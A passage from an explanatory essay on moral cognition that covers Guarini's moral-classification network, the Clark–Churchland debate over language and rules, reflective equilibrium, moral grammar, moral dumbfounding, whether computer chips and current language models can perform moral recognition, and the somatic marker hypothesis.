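To examine the arrangement, Guarini used principal component analysis, which rotates the axes of a space without moving the points. The new first axis runs in the direction where the points vary most. The second runs at right angles to it, in the direction of most of the remaining variation, and so on. He drew each case as a cone whose position, size, tilt and colours showed its place on the first 14 axes.

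The first axis separated the permissible cases from the impermissible ones. Killing, revenge and the suffering of many innocents tended to move a case towards the impermissible end. Self-defence, freedom from an imposed burden and the relief of extreme suffering tended to move it towards the permissible end. The fifth axis grouped the permissible cases more finely. They scored high on it if they involved freedom from a burden or an act that saved many innocent lives, and higher still if they involved both.

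He also wanted a single number for how close a case lies to a whole group of cases. Straight-line distance to the group's centre can mislead, because it ignores how widely the group is spread. Guarini therefore chose Mahalanobis distance, which has the standard formula

D = √((x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x is the position of the case and μ is the centre of the group. S is the group's covariance matrix, a table of how much its members vary on each axis and how much they vary together on each pair of axes. Multiplying by the inverse, S⁻¹, gives differences between x and μ less weight in directions where the group is widely scattered. The ᵀ turns one copy of the differences into a row so that the multiplication gives a single number.

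With one axis, the Mahalanobis distance is a case's distance from the centre of a group divided by the group's standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. Suppose the permissible cases centre on 0 with a standard deviation of 4, and the impermissible cases centre on 10 with a standard deviation of 1. A new case at 6 is closer to the impermissible centre, which is 4 units away, than to the permissible centre, which is 6 units away. But its Mahalanobis distance is 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5 from the permissible group and 4 ÷ 1 = 4 from the impermissible group. By that measure it fits much better with the permissible cases, which are spread widely enough that a distance of 6 is not unusual.

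### A case on the wrong side

Something like this happened in the network, which classed killing to escape an imposed burden as impermissible, as it was trained to do. Measured by Mahalanobis distance, though, the hidden-layer point for such a case was closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones.

Guarini also tested the network on simpler cases. In one of them, he effectively left the act blank by replacing it with a pattern of numbers that the network had never received.

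| What happens in the case | The network's verdict |
|---|---|
| One person kills the other | Impermissible |
| An unknown act brings freedom from an imposed burden | Permissible |
| Killing brings freedom from an imposed burden | Impermissible |
| Allowing death brings freedom from an imposed burden | Permissible |

The natural reading of the learned pattern is that killing counts against an act, freedom from a burden counts in its favour, and killing outweighs freedom from a burden when an act involves both. These are contributory standards, although nobody programmed them in. Guarini has weak contributory standards in mind, which fix whether a feature counts for or against an act but let its weight vary from case to case.

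A strong holist could say that the two features count separately when they occur apart, but that "killing to escape a burden" counts against an act as one indivisible whole. Guarini replies that this would leave the arrangement of the cases unexplained. Adding freedom from a burden moves cases towards the permissible end, and adding killing moves them back, as one would expect if each feature contributed separately. He also does not think that an imbalance in the examples explains why this case lies where it does. The training set had four cases of killing to escape a burden and four of allowing death to escape one, and the test set had 33 of each.

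He suggests that the verdict and the distance disagree because the balance between the features changes inside the network, although each feature keeps its direction throughout. Freedom outweighs killing in the weights leading to the hidden layer, but killing outweighs freedom in the weights leading to the output.

The disagreement may have a simpler cause. An output unit adds up weighted signals, so it divides the hidden space with a flat boundary, while Mahalanobis distance depends on the shape of each group. In the invented example, a boundary at 5 would put the case at 6 on the impermissible side even though it is nearer the permissible group by Mahalanobis distance. No feature's weight has changed between stages. Guarini says he is not committed to this measure and knows of no research on which measure matches people's judgements of moral similarity. The simpler tests and the steady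 effect of each feature support his case for contributory standards better than the odd position of one kind of case, which depends on his choice of measure.

### How much the network proves

The simpler tests also have a weakness, because Guarini gave the network targets before each case was complete. If "Jill kills Jack" received the target "impermissible" before the motive was given, the training itself taught the network to count killing against an act unless further information followed. Its verdict on "Jack kills Jill" would then be weaker evidence that it had generalised from other cases, even though Guarini never trained it on that sentence as a complete case.

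A larger problem is that Guarini chose the labels. Someone who thinks that killing always counts against an act will tend to label cases accordingly, and a network that learns those labels well will reflect that view. Its structure is then evidence about the labels, but little evidence about whether morality has such a structure.

Labels designed by Dancy might have produced a different network. For example, handing a book to its owner could be labelled right, handing it to a thief wrong, withholding it from its owner wrong, and withholding it from a thief right. "Handing over" would then have no constant direction, because its effect would depend entirely on whether the other person is the owner or a thief. A network with a hidden layer can learn this pattern, so the features with constant directions in Guarini's network do not show that every network must have them.

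Guarini argues that learners in general need some constancy in how features count. If features carried no tendency from one case to another, a learner would have to store each verdict separately and could not judge new cases. Dancy recognises this problem and allows features a default direction, which context can reverse. The book cases suggest that the constancy need not lie in each feature. A learner could handle new books and new thieves without assuming that handing a book over tends to be right or wrong, provided it could tell who owned what. But a short principle would then describe what it had learned, namely that people should have what belongs to them. If a reversal is regular enough to learn, it may also be regular enough to state as a principle, a difficulty for particularism that Jackson, Pettit and Smith pressed.

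Guarini's best argument that an outweighed reason can remain in force is a thought experiment, not a result from the network. A large man gets stuck in the only exit from a cave, and the people inside can escape only by killing him. In a second version they need only wound him badly, and in a third they need only ask him to make an effort. Even someone who approves of all three acts will probably find the killing more like the wounding than like the request. That makes sense if killing still counts against the act when saving everyone outweighs it. If the objection to killing had disappeared, the killing should seem as innocent as the request. This is convincing about the cave, but Dancy claims only that a reason can disappear, so he can accept that this one does not.

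The network is also tiny, with 57 units, and Guarini says it is not biologically realistic. It deals with only two people and two acts, so regular patterns may be easier to find than in ordinary life. Language models have vastly more weights and learn from ordinary text, so searching them for moral features is a much larger task.

### Standards that nobody has stated

Even so, the network shows that someone who learns only from examples, and never hears a principle, may end up with a pattern that works like one. Guarini calls a standard implicit when it exists only in the weights. It becomes explicit when another system, or another part of the same mind, extracts and represents it. On this view, Churchland's Aunt Betty could have lost every principle she could once state but kept the implicit standards that let her share out the pastries fairly.

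Extraction can go wrong, so a person may sincerely say that she judges by one standard and then find that her reaction to a new case does not fit it. Guarini thinks this could explain why people are sometimes surprised by their own judgements. It could also explain how moral argument by comparison works. Someone who condemns killing to escape a burden may feel that it resembles cases she accepts, look for the features that make them seem alike, and either change her verdict or decide that the resemblance misled her.

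Some implicit standards may be too complicated to state usefully. *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, an earlier paper by Guarini, gives a central place to "surveyable" standards, which are limited in length and complexity. A full statement of a standard could grow long because the same feature can have different effects in different cases. Careful planning makes it worse to kill bank tellers in a robbery, but in a war of self-defence, planning how to fight within the laws of war may make the killing less bad by keeping it from getting out of hand. The short standard that killing counts against an act can still hold, since planning changes only how much the killing counts. It fails if the list of conditions under which killing stops counting against an act, or counts in its favour, also becomes too long for anyone to use. Guarini raises the possibility of a middle position, in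 which features have strong tendencies that can be measured mathematically but not fully listed in ordinary language. He does not claim that human morality is like this, and sees no reason to think that his network is.

The network cannot make its own standards explicit. Guarini (2013) writes in *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences* that the network on its own can neither represent reasons nor offer them to anyone. It also depends on Guarini to describe each case in the right terms. In one of his two example cases, Jack rapes Jill, and in the other, Huey enslaves Dewey. The descriptions have no act in common, and a person who knew only that both were wrong might see no further similarity. Once she learned the concept of autonomy, the ability to direct one's own life, she could suddenly see both as violations of it. The network would need new descriptions and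 more training to do the same, and Guarini doubts that such slow retraining could explain so sudden a change in a person.

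## What language and justification add to recognition

In Guarini's example, a person learns the concept of autonomy and suddenly sees what rape and enslavement have in common. A new word lets her see this without years of practice. The philosopher Andy Clark thinks that Churchland and the Dreyfus brothers neglect how language helps people in this way. He agrees with them that the brain works by trained recognition, but argues that moral thought depends just as much on words, rules and public discussion. He first made the case in 1996 and returned to it in *Word and Action*, which appeared with a reply from Churchland and a rejoinder from Clark in *Moral Epistemology Naturalized*, edited by Campbell and Hunter (2000).

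### What words do for a pattern recogniser

Clark argues that a learning procedure given examples tends to find only fairly superficial regularities, and to miss those that depend on how things are related, unless it begins with some knowledge of its subject. New labels can make the missed regularities easier to find. For example, a run of cards from nine to king and a run from ten to ace are different hands, but a player who calls both "straights" can see at once that they are alike.

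Clark's best evidence is an experiment in which chimpanzees learned to link one plastic token with pairs of matching objects, such as two shoes, and another with mismatched pairs, such as a shoe and a cup. They could then judge whether two pairs showed the same relation. For example, two cups go with two shoes, and a shoe and a cup go with a ball and a banana. Chimpanzees without the token training could not learn to do this. Clark suggests that each pair brings its token to mind, so the animal only has to compare two tokens.

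Words like "promise" and "greedy" may help children in the same way, by giving them a reason to look for what very different acts have in common. The experiment supports this only by analogy, since it concerned shoes and cups. It is also evidence only that labels help, not that rules or arguments do.

To explain what rules and arguments contribute, Clark relies on the linguist Ray Jackendoff, who holds that putting a thought into words keeps it steady enough to examine. A person can then separate the steps of an argument and return to each later. Clark sees a parallel in arithmetic. Research by the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene suggests that people share a rough sense of quantity with infants and other animals, but need number symbols to tell 52 from 53. Clark objects to Churchland's description of moral rules as a pale and partial reflection of a person's real moral character, comparing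 it to calling a plough a pale reflection of the ability to farm.

### What a stated principle makes possible

Suppose a teacher is very good at judging which pupils should get extra time for an essay, but has never said how she decides. Her colleagues could learn to do the same only by watching her for years. Then she explains that pupils get more time if something outside their control has held them up. The other teachers can now do roughly what she does, and pupils know what to expect. A parent can object that she refused a boy who was nursing his mother. She has to admit that this doesn't fit, and from then on she asks about a pupil's home before deciding. When a flood closes the school, the staff can work out what to do about the essays even though they have never dealt with a flood before.

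The principle may also be a worse guide than her skill. If she has been allowing for pupils who exaggerate but left this out of the principle, a colleague who has only her words will believe excuses that she would doubt. McDowell expects this kind of gap between any set of rules and what a good person knows.

Clark emphasises the public uses of principles most. When people with different interests must agree on a euthanasia policy, they summarise what each side needs and exchange proposals until they find one that most of them can accept. Each person may understand far more than they can put into words, but the others can hardly negotiate over what they haven't been told.

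Bruce Hunter, one of the collection's editors, objected to Clark that although words may help people to learn and to judge one another, it does not follow that anybody acts by following a rule. Clark replied that people also judge their own choices. Someone who is about to act may ask how she would feel if somebody else did the same, and then change her mind. A rule can thus affect what she does even if it played no part in her first impulse.

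### How much Churchland accepts

Churchland concedes in his reply, *Rules, Know-How, and the Future of Moral Cognition* (2000), that an account of brain mechanisms alone "will be missing something vital". Language lets a society preserve its knowledge for longer than a lifetime, discuss how to apply it, and penalise violations consistently.

Churchland still rejects the traditional idea that moral people carry rules in their heads and act on them. He thinks rules belong outside the head, like the paper a child uses to make adding large numbers easier. Rules depend on recognition, because a rule, like advice to a beginner at basketball, is useless to people who cannot recognise the things it mentions. He adds that most human social life, like that of wolves and baboons, runs without stated rules until something goes wrong.

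Being able to talk did not make up for impaired recognition in a patient known as Boswell, whom Churchland (1998) describes in an earlier paper. After an infection damaged his brain, he could not see anything wrong in pictures of threatening scenes, and he readily made up innocent explanations for them. He also could not read negative emotions in faces or remember anything new for more than about forty seconds, so it is hard to say exactly which ability had failed.

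In his rejoinder, *Making Moral Space*, Clark agrees with much of this, including the claim that there has been real moral progress. He thinks the remaining disagreement is about what words do and what morality is. As he reads Churchland, people use words mainly to store and share a skill at living together that other social animals also have. Clark himself thinks words partly create the moral world in which people have to find their way. For example, patients have a right to refuse life-prolonging treatment. If lawyers start calling this a "right to die", it begins to look like an argument for letting doctors assist suicide, which "right to refuse treatment" did not suggest.

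Churchland and Clark disagree less than they seem to, since Churchland also says that corporations, stock markets and supreme courts exist only because of the rules that govern them. But Churchland thinks moral understanding will improve as science has, partly by absorbing new ideas from brain science, while Clark thinks societies can develop in many directions, depending on the words and institutions they happen to adopt, and that people could flourish in quite a few of them. Neither has evidence to settle this. They agree that recognition without words is not enough for moral life as people now live it.

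### Explaining a judgement and justifying it

Clark and Churchland are mostly describing how people think, and even a complete description would leave open whether people think well. An explanation of a moral judgement gives its causes, and it is hard to get from those to a justification, which gives grounds for believing that the judgement is right. Ward (2005), in *Defending Ethical Naturalism*, finds both projects in Churchland's work, which tries to explain how people come by their values and why some values are better than others.

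Suppose a network is trained on a thousand moral judgements by respected citizens of a town where slavery is legal. The citizens say that it is right to return a runaway, wrong to hide one, and acceptable to beat a slave who survives the beating. The network matches their judgements on all 200 new cases, so it has not just memorised the old ones. By the usual tests it has learned perfectly, and an engineer could trace every answer back through its weights.

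A second network of the same design, trained on the judgements of the people whom the citizens own, could match those judgements equally well while giving the opposite answer about runaways. Both networks fit their examples perfectly, so fit cannot show which is right, and the weights explain how each network reaches its answer without justifying it.

Churchland's answer relies on his comparison with science. People have to live with the results of their practices, and this experience can correct what their teachers told them. He points out that the rules in the Book of Exodus allowed an owner to beat a slave as long as the slave did not die. He counts the abandonment of such rules as progress, gained through more than two thousand years of further social experience. He thinks most of this progress is in institutions, and doubts that the average North American today has a much better character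 than people had in the ancient Levant.

Churchland argues that scientific and social inquiry both have a fixed part and a part that people can shape. Legislators cannot change basic human nature by writing new laws, just as engineers cannot change the laws of nature by building new things. This answers a possible objection that an experiment tests ideas against a fixed world, whereas people make the social world themselves.

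This reply is reasonable, but it leaves open what counts as a mistake. A network in training has its outputs checked against answers supplied in advance, but ordinary experience does not give a society such answers. After a slave revolt, the rebels may draw the lesson that slavery has failed, and the owners that they should have hired more guards.

Ward considers a version of this objection, that Churchland's account needs some ways of living together to be "optimal" and so brings in a standard from elsewhere. He replies that there is nothing unnatural about a plant flourishing or failing to flourish in its surroundings. He holds that a society's success is similar, and that people judge it by interests and values that develop along with their picture of the world. The comparison does not help much, because a slave economy can last for centuries, and its owners judge it by human interests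 too.

Ward has a better answer, drawing on Flanagan's idea of "mere" socialisation, in which nobody takes a critical attitude to what they are learning. Moral learning is more than this if a society has public forums where people with different points of view can challenge accepted judgements. Churchland similarly praises the Enlightenment for creating lasting institutions for comparing and criticising ways of life. The slave-owning town fails this test badly, because the people who know most about slavery have no say in judging it.

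However, the idea that they should have a say is itself a moral principle, and the owners reject it. Churchland seems to recognise this difficulty. He describes a healthy moral brain as one with "suitable" prototypes, but adds that the meaning of such words depends partly on genuine moral understanding, so he does not expect brain science alone to define them.

Science also relies on standards that no experiment can prove. A failed prediction counts against a theory only if theories are supposed to predict things. But scientists rarely argue about that, whereas slave owners and the enslaved disagree about what would count as success. Campbell and Hunter add in their introduction that a scientist studying scientific reasoning uses the same general kind of reasoning, while one studying moral reasoning normally uses non-moral methods, so the moral standards needed to assess it may never enter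 her work.

### Reflective equilibrium

People don't have to start from nothing to criticise the moral judgements they grew up with. The best-known procedure is reflective equilibrium, which the political philosopher John Rawls named in 1971. People adjust their principles and their judgements about cases until they fit each other.

Suppose a woman in the slave-owning town begins with the judgements she feels surest of when she is calm, well informed and has nothing to gain. These include that pirates did wrong when they captured sailors from the town and sold them abroad, and that her neighbours do right when they return runaways. To explain her judgement about the sailors, she adopts the principle that nobody may sell a person who has not agreed to it. This also condemns slavery in the town, so she has to revise her views. She could drop the principle, but then she would need another explanation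 of what the pirates did wrong. She could restrict it to people born in the town, but then she would have to say why birthplace matters so much. Or she could decide that her neighbours are wrong to return runaways.

She goes back and forth in this way until her principles and judgements support one another. In the fuller version, which philosophers call wide reflective equilibrium, she also considers rival principles and her other beliefs, including what she has heard about the minds and abilities of enslaved people.

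The procedure uses recognition at every step. She has to recognise that the pirates wronged the sailors and that "unless they were born abroad" is a feeble excuse. But recognition alone is not enough, because she ends up rejecting some of the examples she learned from. Training pushes a network towards all its thousand labels, including the bad ones, whereas she can treat a label as a mistake. To do that, she needs the principle in words, because she cannot yet check a verdict against a standard that is only implicit, in Guarini's sense, or put that standard to a neighbour.

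Beliefs that fit together can still be false. A slave owner could add claims about natural inferiority until his outlook was consistent. The wider procedure makes this harder, because such claims can be tested against evidence. But a man who did not care about strangers might reach a stable equilibrium without making any factual errors. Defenders of the method can reply that nobody has a better one. Anyone who uses a principle to refute this man needs a reason to trust that principle, and will probably look for it among their own considered judgements.

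### Moral grammar

John Mikhail, a legal scholar and philosopher, disputes the idea that moral judgement is based on pattern recognition. He argues that people make moral judgements by applying structured rules that most of them cannot state, much as speakers apply the rules of grammar. He models his account on Noam Chomsky's linguistics and builds on Rawls, who had already suggested the comparison with grammar.

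His main evidence comes from cases in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one, a bystander can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In another, he can stop it only by throwing a man off a footbridge into its path. Most people accept turning the trolley and condemn throwing the man. Yet in both cases the bystander acts deliberately, five people live and one dies, so these features alone cannot explain the difference.

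Mikhail proposes that the mind first works out the structure of the act. It puts the events in order, identifies what causes what, and separates the bystander's goal from his means and from side effects. It then applies rules like those of criminal law, which forbid killing people or using force on them without their consent. An exception allows harm as a side effect if the good is large enough and there is no better way to achieve it. The exception can cover the death on the side track, which can count as a side effect, but not throwing the man off the bridge, which is the means of saving the five.

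Mikhail's theory is precise enough to test with another pair of cases, in which the side track loops back towards the five. In one, a heavy man's body stops the trolley. In the other, a heavy object stops it, and a man who happens to be standing in front of the object dies. People are more willing to accept the death in the second case, as Mikhail would predict, but the difference is much smaller than between the side-track and footbridge cases. Whether the death is a means or a side effect evidently matters, but so does something else, perhaps the use of physical force.

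Churchland could accept some of this, because a trained network might learn to tell means from side effects. His account of nearby prototypes would then have to cover how the parts of an act relate to each other, as well as overall resemblance. The two views disagree more about how people acquire the ability, since defenders of moral grammar have usually held that much of it is innate. *The Neuroscience of Moral Judgment* places moral grammar in a first wave of work, from about 2000 to 2010, and describes a later shift in research from strong assumptions about innateness towards moral learning.

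Even if Mikhail is right, his rules explain moral judgements without justifying them. The comparison with language also fails here, because the speakers of a dialect cannot all be wrong about its grammar in the way that a whole town can be wrong about slavery.

### Reasons that come after the verdict

Public argument and reflective equilibrium are useful only if reasons can change people's judgements. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt raised doubts about how often they do. Around 2000, he and two colleagues told students a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who have sex once, use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it and tell nobody. Most students said this was wrong and mentioned dangers such as birth defects or emotional damage. When the interviewer reminded them that the story ruled these out, many gave up their reasons but kept their verdict, saying they just knew it was wrong.

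Haidt used the term "moral dumbfounding" for cases where people hold to a moral verdict they can't justify. He concluded that a quick intuition usually produces the verdict, and that reasoning mostly comes afterwards to defend it. Many researchers now accept part of this view. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science* reports that strictly rationalist accounts have given way to ones in which unconscious or heuristic judgements play an important role.

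Critics have questioned whether the students had run out of reasons. In 2015, Edward Royzman and colleagues found that many participants did not believe the encounter would be harmless. Others thought incest was wrong whatever its consequences, which is a reason even if an interviewer will not accept it. When the researchers excluded both groups, hardly anyone still counted as dumbfounded. Cillian McHugh and colleagues later replied that people do not apply such principles consistently, and still found some dumbfounding. The effect is probably real but less common than the first interviews suggested. The story is also a slightly unfair test, because participants are told that everything turned out well, which Julie and Mark could not have known beforehand.

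When a person or a language model reaches a verdict first and finds a reason later, the reason is poor evidence of what caused the verdict, but it may still be a good reason. The woman in the slave-owning town might have felt sick at an auction before she had any argument against slavery. Her neighbours can still check whether the argument she found later holds. Haidt accepts that hearing other people's reasons can change a person's intuitions, and he thinks people change their intuitions this way more often than through their own reasoning.

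## Whether computer chips can do the recognising

Recognition is only part of moral judgement, but a machine that could not tell a theft from a loan could hardly apply principles about stealing. The objection that chips cannot recognise such differences is partly about engineering, so it can be tested with arithmetic. Churchland gives figures that make the objection look strong.

### Eight signals at a time

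Churchland compares the brain with a computer's central processor, the chip that carries out a program's instructions. An old processor represents eight bits at a time, each a 0 or a 1, and a very good one perhaps 128. The retina's 100 million cells all work at once, and each can be active to any degree. Even his small face-reading network sends 4,096 signals through all 327,680 of its connections at once, while the old processor performs eight elementary steps. The brain's 100 trillion connections can also all work at once. He concludes that the ordinary processor is bound to be "a comparative dunce" at this kind of task, because the rules in its program "simply take too long to apply".

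He criticises programs that follow rules someone has written out for the task, as in computer chess. He does not argue that a chip could never run a neural network. Still, anyone who doubts that chips can recognise moral patterns could cite his figures, since eight signals at a time seems far too few.

Whether a machine works in parallel or in series matters less than it seems, because the units in a layer do not depend on one another's results. A parallel machine works out all 80 units of the middle layer at once. A serial machine, which takes one step at a time, can work out the first, store the answer and go on to the second, so it gets the same 80 numbers but takes longer. The layers have to be worked out in order, but that is also true of the brain.

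Computer chips can in principle handle the "very many dimensions", since each extra dimension only requires more memory and more steps. They can also approximate smooth levels of activity, since eight bits can represent 256 levels and 16 bits can represent 65,536.

Paul and Patricia Churchland, in *Could a Machine Think?* (1990), explain a more general result from the mathematicians Alonzo Church and Alan Turing. Given the right program, enough memory and enough time, a standard digital computer can compute any function that has a step-by-step procedure. Church's part is a thesis that nobody can formally prove, because "step-by-step procedure" is an informal idea. It is also an assumption, though a reasonable one, that human responses follow such a function. Someone who rejects that assumption has a more basic objection to machines than the number of bits in a processor. But if recognition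 works as Churchland thinks, by multiplying signals by weights and adding them up, a computer can certainly do it, given time.

### How much time

For his chess example, Churchland imagines a fairly modest chip that makes 100 million elementary calculations a second. If each connection takes one calculation, the 327,680 connections in the face network take about 3.3 milliseconds. He allows ten milliseconds for a signal to pass from one layer of neurons to the next, so the chip would finish first. Multiplying may take the chip more than one step. Even at ten steps per connection, it would need about 33 milliseconds, while people take up to a few tenths of a second to read a face.

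At the scale of a brain, however, one pass through 100 trillion connections would take a million seconds, or 11.6 days.

That is too pessimistic for a single act of recognition, which need not involve the whole brain. Churchland estimates that the brain has roughly 1,000 populations of neurons, or about 100 billion connections per population, and on his account reading a mood takes only four or five layers. Five layers, at one population each, would have 500 billion connections. The modest chip would take 83 minutes to get through those, which is too slow for noticing during a conversation that someone is upset.

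The objection is therefore a strong one against that chip, but it concerns speed, and chips have become much faster. The chipmaker NVIDIA lists its Rubin processor, in full production in 2026, at up to 17.5 quadrillion operations a second on eight-bit numbers. Each connection needs two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so 100 trillion connections would take about 11 milliseconds. Churchland's old processor also used eight-bit numbers, but Rubin handles a huge quantity of them in parallel.

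Memory is a tighter limit. At one byte per connection, the weights of a brain-sized network would fill 100 terabytes. A Rubin processor holds 288 gigabytes, so the network would need 348 of them, which fit into five racks. Each processor takes about 15 milliseconds to read its own memory once, so a full pass through the network would take at least that long.

| Network | Connections | At 100 million calculations a second | On Rubin processors, at best |
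|---|---|---|---|
| Churchland's face network | 327,680 | 3.3 milliseconds | well under 1 millisecond (one processor) |
| Five retina-sized populations | 500 billion | 83 minutes | 13 milliseconds (two processors) |
| Whole brain | 100 trillion | 11.6 days | 15 milliseconds (348 processors) |

The last column is optimistic because it uses the manufacturer's peak figures and leaves out the time signals take to travel between processors. A real synapse also does more than multiply by a fixed number. But there is a lot of room for error, because even if each connection needed a thousand times as much arithmetic, the 348 processors could do the sums in about 33 milliseconds. They would need more memory if each synapse took more than one byte to describe.

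The brain still uses far less power, about 20 watts. NVIDIA's plan for a 100-megawatt data centre has room for 40,000 Rubin processors, or 2.5 kilowatts for each, so 348 of them would draw about 870 kilowatts. This difference affects how much power a machine needs for recognition, but not whether it can do it.

Speed alone would not produce a working brain, because nobody knows the values of its 100 trillion weights. An engineer would have to find them by training the network. Churchland and Churchland point out that training works even for a function nobody can specify, provided there are enough correct examples. Getting those examples is the hard part for moral judgement.

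### The size of current models

Many people get moral advice from language models, which are now large. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two open-weight models, which means that anyone can download the trained weights. The smaller, V4-Flash, has 43 layers, each 4,096 numbers wide, the same width as the bottom layer in Churchland's face network. It has 284 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, most of which are connection weights. V4-Pro has 61 layers, each 7,168 numbers wide, and 1.6 trillion parameters. The model card for *Kimi K3*, another open-weight model, also gives a width of 7,168, with 93 layers and 2.8 trillion parameters. Kimi (2026) describes it as the first open model of that size.

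The model keeps a separate list of 7,168 numbers for each token, a word or piece of a word, so a message of 140 tokens, or roughly 100 words, occupies about a million numbers in each layer. The optic nerve carries a similar quantity. According to Churchland and Churchland, it delivers almost a million signals to the brain at once, since the retina has already condensed what its 100 million cells pick up.

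The largest of these models has about 3% as many parameters as the brain has synapses, but the two are not equivalent. A parameter is a single number, fixed after training and reused across tokens, while a synapse is a living junction that works by chemistry and changes with use. These models also use only some of their parameters for each token, 13 billion in V4-Flash and 104 billion in Kimi K3. A system with fewer connections but better training might recognise betrayals better than one with more, so tests on actual moral cases are much more informative than either count.

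Hardware is now much faster than Churchland's modest processor. Assuming one calculation per parameter, that processor would take 130 seconds to generate each token with V4-Flash, and about five hours to generate a 100-word answer.

### Simulated recognition

Churchland bases his view of the brain partly on almost three decades of research with artificial neural networks. Researchers ran those networks as simulations on digital computers, so some of his best evidence that networks can recognise things is also evidence that chips can. The rules in the programs were instructions such as "multiply this signal by that weight", and a chip can follow these while the network it simulates has no rule about faces or theft.

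A simulated adding machine gives real sums, even though a simulated storm gets nothing wet, so being simulated doesn't by itself make recognition unreal. If recognising a smile means sorting smiling faces from others, a simulated network that does this with real photographs has recognised the smiles in them, but sorting may not be enough if recognising a smile means understanding what it is.

The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that running a program does not amount to understanding. He imagined a person who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rule book for answering questions written in Chinese. The answers are so good that readers outside think a fluent speaker wrote them, but the person in the room doesn't understand a word. Searle later extended the argument to neural networks by imagining a gymnasium full of people, each playing the part of one neuron.

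Churchland and Churchland agree that the room does not understand Chinese, but deny that Searle has shown why. His argument assumes that manipulating symbols can never produce meaning, which is nearly the conclusion he wants. They compare him to someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no glow and decides that light cannot consist of electromagnetic waves. The moving magnet does produce such waves, but it moves far too slowly for them to be visible.

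They answer the gymnasium example by pointing out that no single neuron understands English either. A full-scale version, with a person for every neuron and a child running along every connection, would need at least 100 trillion people, the populations of more than 10,000 Earths. They call it a "large, slow, oddly made but still functional brain" and expect that it would think, though they don't claim to know this. This seems about right. Searle's examples make it hard to imagine a machine understanding anything, but some true things are hard to imagine.

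Some chips imitate nerve tissue more directly. Carver Mead and his colleagues at the California Institute of Technology built an artificial retina and an artificial cochlea, the part of the inner ear that turns sound into nerve signals. They based the circuits on a cat's retina and a barn owl's cochlea. The chips responded in real time to real light and sound, and their output closely resembled that of the organs. The Churchlands concede that the artificial retina didn't see anything, because it had no brain to send its output to. Still, the chips are modest evidence against the idea that only living cells can do this kind of work.

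The Churchlands doubted in 1990 that programs made of written rules would ever think, because they had become slow and clumsy at ordinary tasks like recognising objects. They were much more hopeful about artificial systems modelled on the nervous system, and saw "no principled reason" why science could not build an intelligent one. The figures about eight-bit processors come from someone who had argued 25 years earlier that a machine might think.

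### What a body might add

A better objection is that human recognition involves more than patterns. Someone who sees a person being bullied may feel her stomach tighten before she has named what she is seeing. If that feeling is part of how she recognises cruelty, a chip lacks something that more speed won't provide.

Churchland has discussed two patients with brain damage whose cases bear on this question. One is Boswell, the man who saw nothing wrong in pictures of threatening scenes. His infection had damaged the lower part of both temporal lobes, including an area that helps people tell faces apart and read their expressions. He could no longer recognise film stars and presidents whose faces he had known well. The infection seems to have damaged the parts of his brain that do the recognising, so his case is poor evidence that recognition needs a body.

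The other, known as EVR, was a respected accountant, a devoted father and a faithful husband. When he was in his mid-forties, surgeons removed a tumour from the ventromedial part of his frontal lobes, low behind the forehead. His IQ remained 140, but within six months he had lost his job through irresponsibility and made several ruinous financial decisions. His wife divorced him, and he then married a prostitute, who soon left him. Brain scans showed that the operation had damaged the ventromedial cortex and its connections to the amygdala, a structure involved in fear and anxiety. He could still reason about choices, but apparently no longer felt the unease that would have stopped most people from making the ones he did.

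The neurologist Antonio Damasio and his colleagues explain such cases with the somatic marker hypothesis. If a choice turns out badly, the body's reaction becomes linked to that kind of choice. When the person later faces a similar choice, a trace of that reaction returns and steers her away, often before she can say why.

The main test is the Iowa Gambling Task, in which people draw cards from several decks and gradually learn which ones pay. In every ten cards, one deck might pay $100 a card but cost the player $1,250 once, while another pays $50 a card and costs $250 once. Over those ten cards, the player loses $250 with the first deck and gains $250 with the second. Researchers also measure skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats slightly. *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task*, a review, reports that patients with ventromedial damage reacted to wins and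 losses as they happened but did not develop the reaction beforehand that would have distinguished a bad deck from a good one.

In people without such damage, the link between sweating and good choices is weaker than the hypothesis might suggest. Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues (2019), in *Sweating the small stuff*, combined 15 studies and found a correlation of 0.22 between anticipatory skin responses and performance. The relationship is real but accounts for only about 5% of the variation in performance between players. The studies were uneven, and few reported following standard procedures.

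*Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* used a task in which the payoffs changed over time, and its data did not support the hypothesis. The paper also describes an experiment by Fernie and Tunney, whose participants played well although their skin responses never differed between the decks. The experimenters asked them every ten cards what they knew about the game, and most began to show partial knowledge around the twentieth card.

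This fits a common criticism, that players may simply work out which decks are better. *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making* lists others, including that it is unclear whether the emotion comes before or after the choice. Defenders reply that other kinds of evidence also support the hypothesis, and that critics wrongly take it to mean that markers must be unconscious or replace reasoning. The reply is fair, but it leaves a weaker hypothesis, that bodily feeling helps people choose well but they can sometimes manage without it.

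Even the strong version would be a claim only about human beings. EVR grew up with a brain that used bodily warnings, and then lost them. A system that never had a body may do the same job by other means. A short program that keeps a running average of what each deck has paid will soon avoid the bad ones, with no bodily response at all. Churchland and Churchland argue more generally that demanding that an artificial mind share every power of the brain is like demanding that a flying machine lay eggs.

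The card game makes this look easier than it is, because it shows players their losses as numbers, and the harm of humiliating a friend isn't measured that way. People learn how bad humiliation is partly by feeling it themselves, whereas a language model has to rely on what people have written about it. They have written a great deal, so the model may learn very well which remarks humiliate people and how badly they take it. It is harder to say whether the model could grasp what is bad about the experience. The two patients' cases don't help answer that, because both patients had already lived with ordinary feelings for decades.

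In an essay for Big Questions Online, Howard discusses the related claim that robots cannot understand or express emotion. He replies that only research can settle what machines can do. He recalls the philosopher Auguste Comte, who declared in the 1830s that science could never discover what the sun is made of, just as scientists were developing the method that would do it. Comte's mistake is a good reason to be wary of confident predictions of failure, but it is not evidence that machines will succeed.

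EVR's case suggests how to look for the answer. Anyone who tested only his intelligence after the operation would have declared him well, because the damage appeared only when he had to run his own life. A machine could likewise do well on test questions and badly over months of real decisions. This is more worrying in a system that manages someone's money than in one that answers a question and leaves the decision to the person who asked.

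## How language models pick out what matters morally

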